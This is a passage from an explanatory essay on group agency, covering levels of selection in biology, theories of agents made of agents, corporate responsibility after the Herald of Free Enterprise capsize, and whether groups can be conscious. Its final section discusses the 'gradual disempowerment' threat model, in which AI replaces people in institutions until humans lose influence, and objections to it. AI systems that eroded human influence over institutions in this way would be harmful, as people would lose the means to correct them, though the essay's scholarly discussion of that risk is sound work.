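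The methods differ more seriously when groups have no effect, as in George Williams's example of a herd of fleet deer. Suppose fast deer have 5 fawns and slow deer 4, whichever herd they live in, and that one herd is 80 per cent fast and another 20 per cent. The Price equation gives a between-group part of 0.09, although the herd has no effect on how many fawns a deer has. Contextual analysis correctly gives zero for the herd and 0.25 for the individual. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* uses contextual analysis for this reason in its study of aggressive mating by males.

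Contextual analysis has the opposite weakness. If each herd's pasture could support exactly 50 fawns, and fast deer still had one more fawn than the slow deer beside them, the herds would do equally well and Price's between-group part would be zero. But a deer would do worse among fast competitors, so contextual analysis would attribute −0.09 to the herd. Gardner objects that contextual analysis does not describe group selection in the traditional sense, because it measures the success of individuals, not groups. His objection fits this case well, but Price's split is misleading in the case without competition.

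### Can levels of selection conflict?

Biologists often say that selection favours helping between groups and opposes it within them, as if these were two separate forces. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, asks how this is possible if a group consists only of its members. If one non-helper in group B had a sixth offspring, the within-group part would go from −0.16 to −0.17, and the between-group part would fall from 0.36 to 0.345 because the group's average would rise. Bourrat shows that contextual analysis and the neighbour approach have the same problem, because in all three methods a change to one individual generally alters the measured strength of selection at both levels.

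Okasha defended the independence of levels by arguing that a group's success must depend on some features of its members, but not necessarily on how much they reproduce. For example, how many children a person has doesn't depend on how many cells she has. Bourrat replies that fitness concerns long-run growth. Bodies cannot grow forever, so one type of cell can keep spreading only by helping to produce more bodies. Even the *t* haplotype, which has an advantage within each male mouse that carries it, can last only as long as there are mice.

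Whether helpers do better overall also depends on the time span. If groups A and B never mixed and could grow without limit, A's descendants would soon make up nearly the whole population. But the share of helpers among those descendants would keep falling, so their share of the whole population would peak at about 60 per cent in the fifth generation and then fall towards zero. Helpers would keep their advantage only if new groups kept forming, some with many more helpers than others.

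Bourrat proposes a different split that allows levels to be independent in a weaker sense. A biologist would measure a trait in an individual that is alone, and attribute to the group any difference that appears when the individual is with others. Woodlice, for example, resist drying out better in a cluster. One could imagine changing how well a woodlouse resists on its own without changing how much it gains from the cluster. The split works less well for the helpers. If a helper would be just as inclined to help when alone, her trait has no group component, and the whole 0.20 would count as individual selection, although how many offspring she has depends heavily on her group.

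### Bookkeeping, causes and the correct level

On one interpretation, levels are only different ways of accounting for the same facts. Richard Dawkins compared the gene's view and the organism's view to a Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two orientations, neither more correct than the other. Bourrat defended a similar view in *Levels of selection are artefacts of different fitness temporal measures*, arguing that selection among groups is a by-product of selection among individuals. Every method of dividing selection between levels gives the same total, which lends this interpretation some support.

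A stronger claim is that different levels correspond to different causal structures. An experiment could establish this, though birth records alone cannot. If someone swapped a non-helper from group B with one from group A, the animal that moved to A would have 8 offspring instead of 5. Swapping two slow deer between the herds without competition would not change how many offspring either had. Group membership therefore affects reproduction only in the first case, even though the Price equation gives a positive between-group part in both.

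Chicken breeders have made practical use of this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) recounts that breeding from the best individual layers had almost stopped raising egg production, partly because hens injured and killed one another. When breeders selected whole groups of hens that got along, productivity rose by up to 60 per cent in six generations. The groups were families, so kin selection can also describe the result, but selecting groups was still a different breeding practice from selecting individuals.

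Sometimes nobody has collected the evidence that would settle the matter. After Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, the virus became less deadly. Some biologists attributed this to selection among individual viruses, and others to selection among the groups of viruses living in different rabbits. Strains can compete within a rabbit only if it has caught more than one, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the biologists did not know whether each rabbit had caught a single strain or a mixture.

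The encyclopedia's account makes it hard to defend the claim that only one level is correct, because biologists who ask for "the" unit of selection may be asking which thing interacts with its environment, which is copied, which has adaptations, or which ultimately benefits. For the helpers, the gene is copied, while both the animals and their groups affect how many copies there are. Bourrat (2021) argues that some levels are nevertheless objective features of the world, identified by functional units. That would exclude arbitrary lists of animals without implying that only one level is real.

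Much of the research also falls between these claims. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group selection and related models, 68 of which discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Of these, 12 accepted equivalence without qualification, 3 rejected it, and the other 53 either accepted it only in some cases or held that mathematically equivalent models could still explain different things. Only one of the two researchers classified the studies, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

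For claims about agents, the causal question matters most. Anyone can write group A's success as a separate term, but we should attribute a goal to the group only if the group affects what happens.

### If the members explain everything, what does the group do?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a general problem for higher-level causes. If events in a woman's brain fully explain why she raised her hand, it seems redundant to add that her decision caused it. Similarly, if the behaviour of eight particular animals fully explains why group A did well, the group's high share of helpers seems redundant as a cause.

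On one view, a higher-level cause can stay the same while the details below it vary. Stephen Yablo (1992) described a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the redness explains the pecking better than the exact shade does. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) developed this idea into a test. A higher-level fact is the relevant cause if the effect would not have occurred without it, but would still have occurred with different details underneath.

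Group A does well on this test in one way, because a non-helper would have 8 offspring under any of the 45 ways to choose which eight of its ten members are helpers. But if one helper stopped helping, everyone else would have 0.5 fewer offspring. Bourrat makes a related objection that the strength of group-level selection stays the same only when changes among the members happen to cancel out.

The reply works better for groups that decide by a threshold. If seven of nine judges find a defendant liable, one of them could change her mind without affecting the verdict, so the majority explains the verdict better than any one judge's opinion. If the vote is five to four and one judge was undecided until the end, her choice explains the verdict better. On List and Menzies's account, the correct level depends on the case and is sometimes the lower one.

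Something can be a higher-level cause without being an agent. Gas pressure can burst a balloon regardless of which molecules hit the rubber, but the gas has no goal.

### Kulveit's theory of agents made of agents

Some AI researchers want a mathematical theory of agents whose parts are also agents. One reason is that training can give an AI system conflicting aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and one could think of these as smaller agents within it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls the subject hierarchical agency. He compares its present state to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood parts of the problem but had no common mathematics.

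Kulveit mainly requires that a theory represent wholes and parts as the same kind of mathematical object. A theory that represented employees as agents and their company as a contract would fail this requirement. Much of the economics of designing rules for groups would also fail, because it treats people as agents and the group as a mechanism. He also wants the theory to allow levels to have different beliefs, and to allow one level to have aims about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He even hopes it could express what it means for a person to be kind to her own conflicting desires instead of suppressing them.

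We can easily represent a court and a judge as the same kind of object, but List and Pettit's theorem about judges shows that it can be difficult to make the court's judgments as complete and consistent as the judge's.

### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, proposes a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent at any scale is a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. He prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a hierarchy could have something quite different at each layer, whereas coalitions are typically made up of smaller coalitions, just as alliances are made up of countries and countries are made up of provinces.

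In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) mathematically model agents composed of agents. They represent each agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. An outcome's value to an agent is the logarithm of its probability, so the agent favours more probable outcomes. To combine two members with equal weight, they multiply the members' probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The combination is another set of probabilities, so it meets Kulveit's main requirement.

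Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant. Ana gives 90 per cent to Italian, 9 to Thai and 1 to Greek, while Ben gives 90 to Italian, 1 to Thai and 9 to Greek. Together they give about 94 per cent to Italian and 3 per cent to each of the others. Judged by each friend's own values, the expected score rises from −0.358 to −0.318, because the combination gives more weight to the option they both prefer. If they averaged their percentages instead, both scores would fall to −0.445.

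Lee and colleagues prove that joining can benefit every member only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, the combined probability lies between the members' own. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, and if they favour the same one, the member who favours it more strongly loses. Averaging the members' probabilities can never benefit some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are. This kind of averaging amounts to the random-dictator rule, which lets a randomly chosen member decide.

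A coalition can also benefit a member without benefiting all of that member's parts. For example, a company could gain from joining an alliance while one of its departments lost. A more basic weakness of the theory is that it uses the same numbers for what an agent expects and what it wants. This suits a language model, which training rewards for giving high probability to the text that comes next, but it doesn't suit a defendant who expects to lose her case and wants to win it.

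### What selection at each scale adds

One objection to Ngo's project is that a theory with the same form at every scale will leave out what selection does at each scale. Selection may affect how far ahead an agent plans. A company that no rival could bankrupt within ten years could afford investments that take ten years to pay off. Selection may also affect how widely agents cooperate. Ants in a colony survive or die out largely together, which helps explain why they cooperate with one another more than with ants from other colonies. But this would not explain how millions of people cooperate to run a country.

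A defender of the project could answer that a theory of agents need not explain where they come from, just as game theory can analyse a contest without explaining why the players exist. That is reasonable for describing a coalition that already exists, but less satisfactory for predicting which coalitions will last. Helping spreads in groups A and B but declines in groups drawn at random, and the only difference is how the groups formed. The animals behave in the same way, and the gains and losses from helping are the same.

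## Responsibility and consciousness in groups without one viewpoint

A bacterium that causes an infection passes several tests of agency, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. Philosophers who hold companies responsible therefore need to explain what a company has that a bacterium lacks. Most of them don't claim that a company has a mind like a person's.

### What an agent needs to deserve blame

Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that companies can act intentionally because they have an internal decision structure. Lecture notes from Youngstown State University describe this structure as a chart of the positions and levels of power in the company, together with a set of rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Even if one votes yes only to please his boss,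 Gulf Oil joins for its own reasons, such as profit, as long as the vote follows the proper procedure and fits company policy.

John Danley objected that this structure does not reflect how people in companies make decisions, according to Youngstown State University's notes on his reply. French's account also seems to excuse too much, since a bribe that broke company policy would not count as the company's act. French later added that a company can become responsible for harm it never intended if it learns what caused the harm and does not change its practices.

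Philip Pettit starts from whether other people can reason with a company. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues that they can, and that this makes it fair to hold companies responsible. His earlier article "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) gives three conditions:

1. The agent faces a significant choice, in which one option may be right and another wrong.
2. It has access to reasons, meaning that it can judge which option is better.
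3. It has enough control to act on that judgment.

The bacterium fails the second condition, and so does a honeybee swarm. Scouts can assess the size of a cavity, but a homeowner cannot give them a reason to stay out of her wall. By contrast, if she writes to a company about a dangerous product, the board can discuss her letter, change the policy and instruct the staff.

Pettit uses the example of a sealed flask to answer the objection that the staff control what happens, not the company. When water boils in the flask and breaks it, one particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange its work so that if one employee doesn't carry out a decision, another will. The comparison is convincing when employees are replaceable, but less so when everything depends on one manager who ignores the rules.

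A norm has no equivalent of a board. Reformers could argue with the parents who bound their daughters' feet, but nobody could receive a complaint on behalf of foot-binding or decide to change it. Symons and Chua (2024), in *Three Arguments Against Institutional Conscientious Objection, and Why They Are (Metaphysically) Unconvincing*, make a similar distinction between a hospital, an organised group, and healthcare as a whole, a social structure. They follow Deborah Tollefsen, who holds that we treat a group as an agent only when we assume it has a unified perspective. A hospital's policies and records could supply that perspective even if no person or meeting considered everything together.

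People who follow a norm can also organise themselves. The pledge societies had rules and members, so a critic could write to one and get an answer. Pettit thinks blaming a loosely organised group can sometimes encourage it to develop the procedures it needs to respond.

### Foucault's strategies without a strategist

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Michel Foucault called power relations "both intentional and nonsubjective". He meant that people exercise power with definite aims, but these aims can combine into a strategy that nobody devised. Such a strategy is something between a company's policy and a mere pattern.

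Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) applies this idea to prisons. Critics had complained since the early nineteenth century that prisons turned inmates into repeat offenders. Foucault asked what purpose this failure served. One of his answers was that it produced a small, familiar group of criminals whom the police could watch and use as informers.

Jon Elster criticised this way of arguing in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He thought Foucault was attributing intentions to nobody in particular and treating a benefit as if it explained its cause. Elster demands a feedback loop, which here would mean that the benefit helps to keep prisons failing. Such a loop could exist if, for example, police who relied on former prisoners as informers opposed reforms that reduced reoffending. They might have done so, but a historian would have to find evidence that they did and that their opposition mattered.

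Charles Taylor made a milder demand in 1984. He accepted that events can have a logic that nobody intended, as long as we can explain how it arose from what people did intend. Foucault's histories come closer to meeting this demand, because they describe the aims of many officials and reformers in detail. But even if Foucault was right about the prison, only the police, judges and ministers could answer criticism, not the strategy as a whole, and each would be responsible for the part they could have changed.

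### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The official inquiry established who had known what.

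| Person | What he knew or did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant boatswain | He had the job of closing the doors | He was asleep in his cabin |
| Boatswain | He left the car deck while the doors were open | He did not think closing them was his job |
| First officer | He had to make sure that someone closed the doors | He left before anyone had, and reported nothing |
| Captain | He knew the ship was about to sail | He could not see the doors, and took silence to mean that all was well |
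| Managers | They knew that company ferries had sailed with open doors before | They did not warn the other captains |

The crucial failure was in the reporting procedure. The company told captains to assume that a ship was ready unless someone reported a problem, so a captain would hear nothing whether the man responsible had closed the doors or was asleep. According to UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, the captain said he had used the same system as every captain before him, and that the company's senior captain had approved it. The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors.

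The managers had reasons to change this. The company's ferries had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before, and managers had received reports of some of these incidents. In 1985 a captain had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had dismissed the idea with jokes. The company therefore seems to meet Pettit's conditions. The choice affected passengers' lives, the managers had the relevant information, and they could have changed the orders. The case also fits French's later principle, because the company had not changed its ways after the earlier incidents.

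After the disaster, British regulations required crews to close the doors at the berth and positively report that they had done so, as BTW Media recounts. They also required indicators on the bridge. These rules would have helped even if another assistant boatswain had fallen asleep.

### Does blaming the company excuse its members?

The main objection to blaming companies is that it lets guilty people avoid blame. A fine can also hurt shareholders or customers who did nothing wrong. The usual reply is that both a company and its members can be responsible, because the responsibility of one does not reduce that of the other. For example, if two people each knowingly leave the same door open, neither is only half to blame.

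The inquiry into the *Herald* took this approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck* reports that Justice Barry Sheen singled out the captain, the first officer and the assistant boatswain, but also accused the owners of "staggering complacency". He suspended the two officers' certificates.

The criminal courts had more difficulty. When prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, the judge accepted that a company could commit this crime but in 1990 directed the jury to acquit it. The law then required prosecutors to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to represent the company. A company whose managers had each neglected a small part of the problem could therefore escape conviction because its failures were so widespread. Pettit uses the *Herald* to argue that blaming only individuals can leave some responsibility unaccounted for.

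A 2007 law lets British courts convict an organisation if the way its senior management ran it was a substantial part of a gross failure that caused a death. They can't convict individuals of helping the organisation commit this crime, which gives the objection some force. But prosecutors can still charge individuals with ordinary manslaughter as well as charging the organisation.

### Companies with weak wills

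Companies can also fail to do what they have decided is right. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, imagines a furniture company, Chairs 4 All, that declares diversity in hiring and promotion one of its highest priorities. Seven years later, an audit finds that the company has not improved and is less diverse than 90 per cent of similar firms. Silver compares the company to a man who resolves not to eat chocolate at a party and then eats it.

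French thought companies would be less prone to such weakness than people, because their designers can give them rules that override it. Silver thinks they may be more prone to it, mainly because of habit. For example, the executives of Chairs 4 All announce a new goal, but its hiring managers keep hiring as they always have. The managers are following a company routine that the new policy has failed to change, rather than acting on private motives, so it is reasonable to attribute the failure to the company.

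Pettit described a different kind of group weakness, in which members refuse to carry out a decision that the group's earlier judgments require. Silver doubts that this is usually the company's own weakness, because the members are acting on their own motives.

A weak-willed company can be hard to tell from an insincere one. The distinction matters because Silver thinks wrongdoing from weakness is less blameworthy than wrongdoing with full resolve. He suggests checking whether the company normally does what it says and whether the lapse departs from its usual strategy. He also uses Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as an example, imagining that the company had resolved to obey the law. This example is less convincing than Chairs 4 All because, in the real scandal, engineers installed software that recognised when a car was being tested, which looks more like a plan than a lapse.

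Negligence describes the failure of the *Herald*'s owners better than weakness does, since they had not broken any firm resolution about the doors.

Silver warns that watching employees more closely to remedy corporate weakness is expensive and can become a form of domination. He would rather have executives work out in detail how to carry out a resolution and explain it to the staff. At Chairs 4 All, this might mean changing how managers advertise jobs and compare applicants.

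### Could the United States be conscious?

Most philosophers who hold companies responsible deny that companies are conscious, as Silver notes. Amy Sepinwall sees this as a reason not to blame companies, because she thinks it is appropriate to blame only something that can feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that even a company without feelings can have states that play the same role as guilt, such as leading it to admit a wrong and make amends.

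Eric Schwitzgebel questions the assumption that groups lack consciousness. In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), he addresses materialists, who believe that everything, including the mind, is physical. They usually accept that creatures very different from us could be conscious if their parts were organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and others whose brains are spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light. He thinks materialists should accept that these creatures would be conscious if they talked and behaved intelligently.

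The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information. It responds to threats, monitors its own condition and issues statements about itself. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no good reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the country, except that a conscious country seems absurd. One could also take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism, so he doesn't claim to have shown that the United States is conscious.

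A materialist could reply that no conscious thing can have other conscious things as parts. Schwitzgebel finds this rule arbitrary. Suppose that tiny conscious beings entered someone's brain and took over the work of some of its particles without changing her behaviour or the workings of her neurons. The rule would imply that she had lost consciousness.

In "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018), Christian List accepts that groups can be agents but tentatively argues that they lack consciousness. He relies on integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how much the interactions among a system's parts add to what the parts do separately. The theory attributes consciousness to the level where this integration is greatest. In a group, that level is the individual brain, because the connections within each brain are far denser than those between people.

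A rough calculation compares speech among Americans with signals in a single brain. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. If all 340 million or so Americans spoke at once, they would produce about 13 billion bits a second. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if each fired only once a second, they would produce 86 billion signals, more than six times that number. The calculation leaves out writing, sight and computers, and the amount of traffic does not measure how integrated a system is. List's argument gives materialists a principled way to deny that the United States is conscious, but only if they accept a theory that many researchers reject.

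The two views have different implications for moral standing, which something has if its interests matter for their own sake. If the United States were conscious and could suffer, breaking it up might wrong the country as well as its citizens. If List is right, groups can have duties without moral standing. We might still give a company legal rights, but only because doing so benefits people.

Symons and Chua write mainly about hospitals that refuse to provide abortions or euthanasia. They argue that a hospital's long-standing commitments can amount to a conscience, on an account of group attitudes that doesn't require feelings. On List's view, a law could still protect the hospital's refusal, but only the interests of its staff, patients and supporters could justify the law. Lawmakers would have to weigh those interests against those of the patients the hospital turned away.

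### When institutions stop needing people

If states and economies have no morally important interests of their own, the moral question is how they treat people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these institutions treat people fairly well partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately as voters and consumers, and also indirectly, because institutions depend on them to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and obey the law. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing people in these roles, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

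Suppose that a government gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from citizens' work, and that a tenth of workers threaten to strike for a reform that would cost the government 5 units. The strike would cost it 8, so it has a reason to give in. If AI companies later supply 90 of the 100 units, the same strike would cost only 1, less than the reform. The citizens may still have the vote, but they have lost most of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

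Using one institution to correct another may not preserve human influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxed AI companies and distributed the money, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades. Humans could permanently lose influence without anyone having chosen that outcome, and in the worst case could go extinct.

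Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would correct it. People who lose their jobs or their independence are likely to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI use. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness seems unlikely to him. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, likewise replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

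The appeal to voting does not answer the argument, since Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but lose influence. Jedlička's objection is stronger because it identifies people who would have a motive and some means to resist. But his examples also show how much resistance has depended on the need for people's labour. The screenwriters could win concessions because studios still needed their scripts, whereas the machine-breakers did not stop the machines. Organised resistance is therefore more likely to work while employers and governments still need people.
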